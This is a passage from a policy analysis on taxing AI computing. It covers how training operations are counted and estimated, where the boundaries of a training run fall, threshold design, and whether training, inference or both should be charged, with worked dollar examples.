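Asking developers for both methods may also be a weaker check than it seems. Developers usually calculate utilisation by comparing the tokens their chips process each second with the most the chips could process at peak speed. Suppose 1,000 H100s train a dense model with 10 billion parameters and process 5 million tokens a second. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or 30 per cent of the chips' combined peak. Because the 30 per cent comes from the architecture formula, entering it into the hardware formula will make both methods give the same total, even if the developer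 misstated the number of parameters or tokens.

Profilers, programs that count the operations that software performs, could supply a more independent figure. Epoch AI found that they can be very inaccurate, because they overcount some operations and miss others. Some also count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip makers count it as two. The law would have to specify which convention applies to the levy, since the choice could halve a bill.

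Erben and colleagues recommend using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. This average leans towards the lower number. The harmonic mean of 4 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 is about 5.3 × 10^23, where an ordinary average would be 6 × 10^23. It can never be more than twice the lower estimate, however high the other one is. This seems harmless for a threshold, but a taxpayer could cut its bill by lowering only one of its two estimates.

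### Number formats

Chips can store numbers in longer or shorter formats. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, so a chip's peak speed H depends on the format it is using. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peaks for Nvidia's A100 of 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose circuits, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers on its specialised circuits, and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers.

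The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The *Issue Brief* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends the same rule because the number of operations affects what a model can do more than their precision does. Erben and colleagues agree that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

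Counting operations equally at every precision makes the base more stable. If a developer moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and finishes the same training in half the time, a levy on GPU-hours falls by half, but a levy on operations does not change. The developer then pays twice as much in levy for each GPU-hour, even though each 8-bit operation uses less energy and circuitry.

Even under the rule, the hardware method requires knowing the number format. A developer that trained in 8-bit numbers but entered the chip's 16-bit peak speed would report half its operations. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it on a single V100 chip for a week but did not report the number format or which of the chip's circuits they used. Epoch AI reckons that these omissions alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

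Large training runs often mix number formats, so an auditor would need a record for each stage. Where jobs with different formats share a chip and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed for the shortest format. They accept that this may overstate the total, which is a sensible precaution in safety regulation but could double someone's bill in a tax.

If a levy counts only floating-point operations (FLOP), a company could argue that it owes nothing for operations on 8-bit integers. President Biden's executive order avoided this small legal problem by covering "integer or floating-point operations", and a levy should do the same.

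Very short formats raise a harder problem. BitNet, an experimental design, uses parameters so simple that the chip can replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula might then fall to as little as 0.16, which would cut a levy by 97 per cent. They base this figure on the energy BitNet saves. The number of operations would fall much less, because the chip still has to perform the additions. If a levy adjusted for energy savings in this case, makers of other efficient designs could fairly ask for the same treatment.

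### Recomputed steps

A chip needs the intermediate results of the forward pass to carry out the backward pass. Keeping them all can take more memory than the chip has, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed.

In the extreme case, the chip repeats the whole forward pass and performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, a third more. A developer whose chips have plenty of memory can avoid much of this extra work.

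The Commission allows developers to leave recomputation out of the count. The reason, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that the extra operations save memory but do not make the model more capable. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that recomputation should be counted, because narrow counting rules encourage developers to game them, and calls for itemised reports that an auditor can check.

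For a levy, the second view is more persuasive. The Forum's argument depends on using operations as a stand-in for capability, but if the purpose is to charge for computing, a repeated calculation occupies the chip just as much as a new one. Exempting repeats would also create a deduction that is hard to verify. If a developer's chips performed 8 × 10^24 operations and it claimed that 2 × 10^24 of them were repeats, its $80,000 bill would fall by $20,000, and an auditor could test the claim only by examining the training software.

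Recomputation also makes "utilisation" ambiguous. If chips run at 40 per cent of peak and a quarter of their operations are repeats, only 30 per cent of peak goes into the operations that the architecture formula counts. Both percentages are commonly called utilisation. If the levy exempts recomputation, a developer that entered 40 per cent would overpay by a third.

Recomputation is a fairly narrow case of a wider question, which activities belong to a model's total at all.

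### A margin of 30 per cent

Because of these difficulties, the Commission accepts estimates. Developers may use any method, provided that the estimate is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. They should also document their assumptions.

Suppose two companies each perform 10^26 operations. The first reports 7.7 × 10^25 and the second reports 1.43 × 10^26. Both reports are just within the margin, because the true number is 30 per cent above the first and 30 per cent below the second. At $1 per 10^20 FLOP, the first company would owe about $769,000 and the second about $1.43 million, or 1.86 times as much, for the same amount of work.

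A threshold can tolerate this margin of error. Only developers whose true total lies between 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could report a figure that is within the margin but on the wrong side of the EU's threshold, and the Commission can review those cases individually. It can also designate a model as risky regardless of its total.

The margin affects every tax bill, and the company that paid $1.43 million would soon learn to report like its competitor. Honest mistakes might roughly cancel out across many taxpayers, but taxpayers tend to err in the direction that saves them money. If every company reported the lowest figure allowed, revenue would be 23 per cent too low. The government could make up the loss by raising the rate 30 per cent, but only the companies that had reported accurately would then be worse off.

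A tighter margin would help only if somebody could check it. The Frontier Model Forum would accept shortcuts that change the total by less than 5 per cent, but that limit covers only simplified arithmetic and assumes that the inputs are right. Outsiders' estimates are far less precise. Epoch AI sorts its public estimates into three grades and expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, depending on the grade. It gives GPT-4 as an example of the least certain grade, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time. A tax authority would therefore need the developer's own records. Under the AI Act, developers of the largest models must document the computing resources they used and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request.

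Alternatively, a norm tax like Norway's could use one published peak speed for each chip and assume that every chip runs at 40 per cent of it. An hour on an H100 would then always count as 1.42 × 10^18 operations and cost 1.42 cents. But this would in effect be a levy on GPU-hours, weighted by each chip's peak speed. A company that ran its chips at 60 per cent would pay nothing on a third of its operations, while one that ran them at 20 per cent would pay for twice as many as it performed.

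A separate levy on operations is therefore worthwhile only if someone other than the taxpayer can measure how heavily the chips are used.

### Estimating operations from power

In September 2026 a researcher tried, on a small scale, to estimate how many operations a chip had performed from its electricity use and other outside signals. The method was meant to let a verifier make this estimate without seeing the developer's code or data.

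The researcher used a workstation with two linked V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and wrote a program that imitated the training of a language model on random tokens. The tests varied the model's size and shape, the length of the texts and other settings. Of 91 configurations, 88 kept both chips busy at least 80 per cent of the time, and the researcher ran each of those 88 ten times.

The correct count for judging an estimate came from a counter built into PyTorch, the software that ran the training. The counter records the dimensions of each pair of number grids that the program multiplies. Multiplying a grid of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes 2 × m × k × n operations, and the counter adds these up.

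The researcher estimated the number of operations by dividing the energy the chips used above their idle level by a typical energy per operation. The researcher set that typical figure using two-thirds of the configurations, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

The median error was 12.9 per cent with power readings alone. Adding data on memory activity and on traffic between the chips raised this simple estimator's error to 15.1 per cent. A small neural network that combined all three signals reduced the error to 10.4 per cent.

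A median error of 10.4 per cent is a good result for such a simple set-up, and well within the Commission's 30 per cent. On a levy of $1 million, though, it would amount to $104,000, and half the configurations had errors at least that large. An estimate like this could help an auditor spot a company that had reported half its operations, but it is not accurate enough to set the amount owed.

The test conditions also favored the estimator. All 88 configurations used 16-bit numbers and the same general type of model, so the energy per operation varied less than it would among real customers. The power readings came from sensors on the chips' own circuit boards, which a tax authority would need some reason to trust. The estimates became considerably less accurate when the researcher tried to mislead the estimator. Kimpson and colleagues conclude more generally that power measurements alone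 put only a weak limit on how much computing an operator could have done.

Two V100s also have far less computing power than a frontier data centre. Each can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Even running nonstop at that peak, the pair would need almost 1,300 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 H100s in a single cluster by July 2024, with a combined peak about 400,000 times that of the researcher's workstation. In a cluster that size, chips spend more time exchanging data and waiting for one another, which uses energy without adding operations. Nobody can tell from two chips how much that would widen the error.

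## Charging by the size of a training run

A levy on training runs would charge a developer for each model according to the number of operations used to make it. The developer could calculate this number with either of the two formulas already described, but would first have to decide which operations to include.

A training run is a period of computing in which a developer feeds data to a model and adjusts its parameters in response. Making a modern language model takes several runs. In pre-training, usually the largest run, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse dangerous requests. The developer may also have used other models to write some of the training text, trained another to grade answers, and abandoned some smaller runs. Cumulative training compute is the total number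 of operations that count towards the finished model.

Chips perform much the same multiplications in all of these activities, so no physical measurement can show where making the model begins and ends. Somebody has to define the boundary, and the European Commission has defined it in two ways. It counts only the operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters when deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but it counts the cumulative total of operations when deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, the AI Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. A developer can therefore correctly report two different operation counts for the same model.

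### What the Commission counts

As a general rule, the Commission says developers should include in the cumulative total all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities. Its examples show that this rule leaves many choices open.

| The Commission counts | The Commission leaves out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
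| Training the models that a developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that teaches this one |
| | Training reward models, which grade another model's answers |
| | Evaluations and safety tests |

Synthetic data is training material produced by a model. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the operations for all 100, because finding the best 10 required all of them. If the samples are public, it counts none, since they may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer could lower its levy by publishing its synthetic data, though competitors could then use it too.

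Failed experiments would cause more trouble. The operations used to generate synthetic data count if the attempt succeeds, but not if it fails and the developer discards the results. A tax auditor would have to judge, perhaps years later, whether an experiment had failed, and the developer would have a financial reason to say that it had.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities but needed only 3 per cent of the computing used to train the teacher. The Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total. It does not mention the operations needed to run the teacher while the student learns, although its general rule suggests that they count.

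Epoch AI objects that regulators who ignore teacher and reward models miss part of what makes the best models capable. For a levy, the main problem is fairness between payers. Two developers could use the same amount of computing and owe different sums because one used more of it for activities the levy doesn't count.

### Testing the boundary on real models

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule. They would count computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They would leave out the generation of synthetic text that could help to train any model, though they acknowledge that the AI Act lists it among the activities that count.

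They test the rule on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. Updating the parameters with the result took about 10^11, so a levy on parameter updates alone would have covered about 0.2 per cent of the work. Under the second question, the search counts towards the total, because the resulting positions depended on how AlphaGo Zero played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

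The boundary matters far less in their other case, a language model called Tülu 405B. In one stage of post-training, several models answered a set of prompts, another model graded the answers, and the developers trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues leave out the computing used to produce the answers and grades, which other developers could reuse. They count the training and the calculation of how likely an earlier version of Tülu was to give each answer. Together these took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training. At the hypothetical rate of $1 per 10^20 FLOP, the levy would be $5 for this stage and $400,000 for the original training.

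Erben and colleagues would therefore let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. That saves paperwork in regulation, but under a levy those activities could account for nearly $80,000 of a $400,000 bill. Some of them have also grown. Erben and colleagues estimate that one kind of fine-tuning took only about 1 per cent as much computing as pre-training for Meta's Llama 3 405B, while the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of its R1 model's computing for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for the phi-4 model took about 25 per cent as much computing as pre-training it, which it calls a relatively extreme case.

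OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the synthetic data used to train phi-4. A developer that buys text generated by another company's model usually cannot see how many operations were used to generate it, so it would have to guess part of its tax base. If the other company also paid a levy on running its model, both companies would pay for the same computation.

The sharpest disagreement is over merged models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. Under the Commission's rule, the total would be 10^26 operations and the levy $1 million. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 operations and a levy of $100,000. They doubt that combining existing models creates many new capabilities, but they admit that developers could hide computing this way. A levy should follow the Commission's rule,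 because the chips performed all 10^26 operations regardless of how good the merged model is.

### One developer and three bills

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the main run takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer generated some of the training text with an older in-house model of 100 billion parameters, keeping 2 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens it produced. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all 20 trillion adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the large model takes another 3 × 10^24.

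The developer then distils a small version with 25 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 1.5 × 10^24 operations. Running the large model on the same tokens, which distillation requires, takes another 5 × 10^24, more than three times as many. Failed experiments use 10^25 more, and reward models and evaluations use 2 × 10^24.

The narrow boundary in the table covers only parameter updates in the two finished models. The middle column follows the Commission, assuming that running the teacher model counts. The wide boundary covers everything.

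| Activity | FLOP | Narrow | Commission | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 3 × 10^25 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 × 10^24 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Synthetic data | 4 × 10^24 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Training the small model | 1.5 × 10^24 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Running the large model as teacher | 5 × 10^24 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Failed experiments | 10^25 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
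| Reward models and evaluations | 2 × 10^24 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total | 5.55 × 10^25 | $345,000 | $435,000 | $555,000 |

The wide boundary costs the developer 61 per cent more than the narrow one, even with perfect measurement. If the Commission counted only the synthetic text that the developer kept, it would charge $4,000 for synthetic text instead of $40,000.

The small model also shows why a levy should charge for each operation only once, even though a safety rule can count it towards several models. By the Commission's count, the small model's total is 6.5 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Including the 3.7 × 10^25 operations that went into its teacher would raise the total to 4.35 × 10^25, above the threshold. A safety regulator might reasonably want to include them, since the small model gets much of its ability from the large one. But a tax office that billed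 both models on this basis would charge $370,000 twice for the teacher's operations. With ten small models from the same teacher, it would charge for them eleven times.

A wide boundary is simpler to apply because an auditor does not have to sort one activity from another. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar choice for a proposed limit on the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. They think the line is too fuzzy to define perfectly and note that counting all of an AI company's work would be the simplest rule. They still prefer exemptions, partly so that companies can put the rest of their computing into safety research. A small levy would discourage safety research much less than a limit would, so the case for exemptions is weaker. However, counting everything would include the computing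 that serves customers, and whether to charge for that is a separate question.

### Thresholds and sudden bills

A levy could apply from the first operation or only above a certain size. The second option would spare universities and small companies, and governments already have thresholds they could use.

Those thresholds identify models for scrutiny. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

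The EU amended its AI law in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

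If a levy applied to all of a model's operations once the total passed 10^25, a developer would owe nothing just below that threshold and $100,000 just above it. Charging only for the operations above the threshold would remove this jump.

| Total FLOP | Charge on every operation | Charge on all operations if above 10^25 | Charge only on operations above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 | $99,000 | $0 | $0 |
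| 1.01 × 10^25 | $101,000 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 × 10^25 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 × 10^25 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |

With a threshold of 10^26, the jump would be $1 million. Developers would have good reason to stop training just below the threshold, or to choose a counting method that put their total below it. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 and a model's true total is 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission's 30 per cent margin would let the developer report 9.3 × 10^24. That would save the developer $120,000 under the design with a jump, but only $20,000 if the levy covered just the excess over the threshold.

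A jump would also produce odd results when developers update old models. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model, including work after release. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 operations might receive an update two years later that takes another 10^24. At the standard rate the update would cost $10,000, but it would push the model over the threshold and bring the bill to $105,000, most of it for work done two years earlier. A charge on only the operations above the threshold would come to $5,000.

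Charging only for operations above each model's tax-free allowance gives developers a reason to split their work. A single model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would owe $400,000. Five models trained with 10^25 each would owe nothing, and the developer could send each customer's question to whichever model handled it best. Erben and colleagues would not add up the totals of models used together in this way. A levy could close the gap by giving each corporate group one tax-free allowance a year, however many models it trained, so the tax office would not need to decide what counts as a separate model.

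The levy should also have its own threshold, because safety regulators may move theirs for reasons unrelated to revenue. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, since the current one would cover more models than regulators could assess. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, too wide a range to be much help to an agency planning its budget. If the levy used the EU's threshold and the EU raised it to 10^26, a developer with a 5 × 10^25 model would go from owing $400,000 on the compute above the threshold to owing nothing.

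### When the same model takes fewer operations

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later, and the levy would fall from $1 million to about $28,000. If the levy applied only above a threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer could train an equally capable model and owe nothing after about 15 months.

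As with an electricity tax, an oversight agency's income would then lag behind its work, unless developers put their savings into larger runs. Erben and colleagues report that the computing used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Individual developers do not always follow this trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that OpenAI's earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before. GPT-5 broke that pattern. If it had not, it would have needed 10^27 operations for pre-training, and a treasury might have expected about $10 million from it.

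*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included some of the most capable models of their time, and Kaplan attributes the low operation counts to rapid algorithmic progress, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) explains. A levy with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have collected nothing on them. California's threshold would miss them too, if Anthropic counted operations the way California's law requires.

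Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post that people often overestimate the computing behind the company's models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Anthropic's figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. It is unclear whether the figure also includes computing used for synthetic data or for running teacher models, so another developer could not safely compare its own total with Anthropic's.

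The same discussion shows how far off a careful outsider's estimate can be. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, based partly on what the models should cost to run. After the announcement, he considered a figure about four times lower, which he could explain by assuming half as many chips and a slower number format. At the hypothetical rate, the levy would have been $3 million on his first estimate and about $750,000 on his second.

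Gains in training efficiency weaken one of the checks that Erben and colleagues suggest, in which regulators compare each model's performance with its declared operations and investigate any model that does unusually well. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an auditor working from year-old models would expect six times as many operations as an honest developer reported. A company that had found a better training method would look just like one that had hidden five-sixths of its computing, so the auditor could use the comparison only to decide which companies to visit first.

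### Few payers, who already report

Supporters of training compute as a measure can fairly reply that developers know the size of a large run before they start it, because they have to reserve the chips and plan the budget. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks ahead whether a model will pass a threshold. Epoch AI criticises the measure but also defends it as something auditors can check afterwards and compare between organisations.

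The levy would also have few payers. Erben and colleagues would use thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A tax office could deal with their developers individually, as it already does with the largest companies in other industries.

Developers also already have to report some of the information a levy would need. Within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, a developer must notify the Commission, state its estimate and explain how it reached it. This makes a levy on large training runs cheaper to set up than most alternatives, but the notification would be a poor basis for calculating the amount due. The figure may be a forecast made before training, and the developer gives it to only two significant figures. On a reported total of 1.0 × 10^26, rounding alone could leave almost $50,000 of levy uncharged, before any use of the 30 per cent margin.

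Erben and colleagues suggest notifying regulators when the developer allocates the chips, when training ends and when the model is final. A levy could follow the same schedule, with a provisional payment at the start and a settlement at the end.

The small number of payers limits what the levy can raise. If 20 models a year each took 10^26 operations, a charge of $1 per 10^20 FLOP would raise $20 million. Raising the $3 billion that Guterres wants for the Global AI Fund would require a charge of $150 per 10^20 FLOP, or $150 million per model. Renting enough H100s for one such run, at 40 per cent utilisation and a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, would cost about $141 million. The levy would therefore more than double the cost of computing, giving developers a strong reason to move work outside the boundary.

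Companies might also delay releasing their models if the levy fell due only on release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they are put on the market. Anthropic's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December. The November model scored well above the best one the company had released, according to 机器之心. Under a levy due on release, Anthropic would not yet have paid anything for these three. Charging for computing power as it is used would avoid the delay, but the tax office would then need to find out about training runs for unreleased models.

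## Charging for training, inference or both

A levy on computing as developers use it would apply even to models that are never sold. It would also cover inference, the computing used to answer customers' questions, unless the law exempted it. A government could instead exempt training and charge only for inference. The choice would greatly affect revenue, because the largest developers spend billions of dollars a year on each.

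### Where the computing goes

Companies that publish any figures on this subject usually give one for inference and another for research and development (R&D). R&D includes the final training runs for released models, as well as experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released.

OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's bill for cloud computing at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from Anthropic's reported revenue of $4.5 billion and reported gross margin of 40 per cent, assuming that the other 60 per cent of revenue went to running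 its models.

Developers spend a small part of their R&D computing budgets on final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) studied MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. They estimated the number of operations used to train the companies' released models, converted it into chip-hours by assuming a utilisation rate, and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3. They then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

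| Developer and period | R&D computing | Inference | Final training runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | no estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | no estimate |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | no estimate | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | no estimate | 12.3% |

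The shares in the last column are rough. MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent if one family of video models is excluded. The figures also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending.

These companies also do not represent the whole industry. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The balance between training and inference is also shifting. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

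Suppose a developer holds one million standard chips all year. It uses half the hours for R&D, and a tenth of the R&D hours go to final training runs.

| What the levy covers | GPU-hours | Levy at 1 cent per GPU-hour | Rate needed to raise $87.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 438 million | $4.4 million | 20 cents |
| All R&D | 4.38 billion | $43.8 million | 2 cents |
| Inference | 4.38 billion | $43.8 million | 2 cents |
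| Everything | 8.76 billion | $87.6 million | 1 cent |

"Training" can therefore mean a twentieth of this developer's computing or half of it, so people who propose a levy on training need to define the term.

### Charging only for training

The case for charging only for training depends on what an oversight body is for. If the body exists because very capable models are dangerous, and training makes them capable, then the companies that train the largest models create the need for oversight and ought to pay for it. There are few such companies, so the levy is cheap to collect. The argument also assumes that running a finished model adds little to the work of overseeing it.

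Most of the harm that people fear from AI would happen during inference, when a model is running. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, an oversight body investigating the incident would need staff who understood how customers use the model as well as how the developer trained it.

Training computation is related to a model's capability, but only loosely. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and a model can do better at a hard problem by writing out more reasoning before it answers. A developer can therefore get some of its product's ability from inference, which a levy on training alone would not charge for.

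A levy on final training runs alone would have the advantage of few payers, but the rate would have to be high, at 20 cents per GPU-hour in the example above, or 10 per cent of the hypothetical $2 rent. The burden would also be uneven. A charge equal to 10 per cent of the cost of final runs would take 0.96 per cent of OpenAI's R&D computing budget for 2024 and 2.26 per cent of MiniMax's. Denain and Wu suggest that the gap may arise because a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. They caution that they have only three companies and that Z.ai does not fit the pattern. If they are right, a levy on final runs would be relatively light on the developers closest to the frontier, which concern an oversight body most.

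Charging for all R&D would remove that bias. But R&D also includes running models to test them and to produce training data, so someone would have to separate the computing hours spent on this work from those spent serving customers.

### Charging only for inference

Supporters of an inference charge argue that it would raise money for as long as people use AI, which suits an oversight body that has to pay its staff every month. Customers also pay for much of the inference, so invoices already exist. Irwin and colleagues add that the charge would be fairer between countries. Most countries have no frontier developer and few data centres, but nearly all have people who use AI, so a tax at the point of sale would let them collect some revenue. They also cite economists who favour taxing consumption because doing so does not discourage investment in AI itself.

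The argument about steady income is weaker than it seems, because R&D continues between final training runs even though those runs are irregular. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024 and about $8 billion in 2025.

The more serious gap concerns models that a developer keeps to itself, which an oversight body would want to cover. A company could train a very powerful model, use it only for its own research and owe nothing for the training. It would also owe nothing for running the model unless the law charged for internal use, which produces no invoice.

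Epoch AI estimates that around one billion people use OpenAI's products, and many of them pay nothing. A tax set as a percentage of the price would raise no money from these free users, but a tax office could still charge for the chips that serve them.

It is also not obvious who should pay. Cloud companies often run other developers' models on their own chips and sell the output. When Microsoft did this with OpenAI's models before 2026, OpenAI booked 20 per cent of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic books all the revenue and pays for the computing. If the law charged whoever paid for the computing, Microsoft would have owed the levy on its sales of OpenAI's models, while Anthropic would owe it on cloud sales of its own. Epoch AI estimates that the treatment of these sales could change its figures for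 the two companies' computing by 10 to 25 per cent.

### Charging one rate for both

A single rate for training and inference requires fewer assumptions. Both run on the same chips, an oversight body has reasons to look at both, and a broad base can raise a given sum at a low rate. The collector needs only the number of hours and, if the levy is weighted, the type of chip, without having to find out what the chip was doing.

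The obvious objection to a flat charge per chip-hour is that it ignores what the chips are used for. A hospital running a small model to read X-rays would owe as much per chip-hour as a company training the most powerful model in the world. Exempting small fleets of chips would spare many such users, but not a large hospital chain or a national weather service.

Economists have a different worry about taxing the things businesses buy to make other things. The tax adds to the cost at each stage of production, and companies rearrange their work to avoid it even when that is wasteful. This is a strong argument against a heavy tax on computing. It is much weaker against a levy of 1 cent on an hour of computing that costs $2, because a company would not redesign its business to save half of 1 per cent of what it pays to rent chips.

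The best choice depends on how much the levy has to raise and whether it should also change behaviour. A government that wanted to slow frontier training would need a high rate on training, while one that wanted to replace lost income tax would need a large tax on AI use. A levy that only has to fund an oversight body doesn't need to distinguish training from inference, and shouldn't, because the distinction is harder to draw than it looks.

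### When training consists of inference

Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it heavily to teach models to reason. While the model is writing its attempts, the chips perform the same computation as when the model answers a customer.

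Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 64 answers to a mathematics problem, each 10,000 tokens long. At two operations per parameter per token, writing the answers takes 1.28 × 10^17 operations. Training on all 640,000 tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, takes another 3.84 × 10^17, so writing the answers accounts for a quarter of the total. If the developer trains only on the best eight answers, training takes 4.8 × 10^16 operations and the share for writing rises to 73 per cent.

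The share also depends on the unit. Chips usually run further below their peak speed when they write text than when they train on it, and Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning for this reason. If the chips in the example run at 10 per cent of peak while writing and 30 per cent while training on all 64 answers, the two steps take equal time, so writing accounts for 50 per cent of the GPU-hours but only 25 per cent of the operations.

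Suppose a levy charges 2 cents per GPU-hour for training and nothing for inference. A developer that uses a million GPU-hours in this way would owe $20,000 if the law treated the whole process as training, and $10,000 if it treated writing the answers as inference. The developer could strengthen its claim to the lower bill by writing the answers on one group of chips and training on another, which many developers already do for technical reasons. A levy on inference alone would instead encourage developers to describe the writing as part of training.

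A law could classify computing by its purpose and count any computing done to improve a model as training, much as the Commission does for most of a model's cumulative total. That works reasonably well for reinforcement learning, where one company generates the text and trains on it soon afterwards. Synthetic data is harder to classify because months can pass between a model writing a text and somebody training on it. A developer might save its customers' conversations and later decide to train on the best ones. By then, the tax office would already have charged the inference rate for the computing that produced the text.

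One company's inference can also produce training data for another. MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models in a distillation campaign, according to a disclosure by Anthropic that Denain and Wu cite. The chips that ran Claude did ordinary inference for what looked like a customer, but MiniMax used the answers to train its own models. A levy based on purpose would have to treat those chip-hours as training, but only Anthropic could have reported them, and it had not known what the answers were for.

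It is hard to say how much computing falls into this category. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pre-training, so the amount there may be modest. It is probably larger in post-training, which relies much more on model-written text.

If training and inference are charged at the same rate, how a developer divides GPU-hours between them doesn't affect the bill. A million GPU-hours at 1 cent each come to $10,000.

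### Telling the two apart from outside

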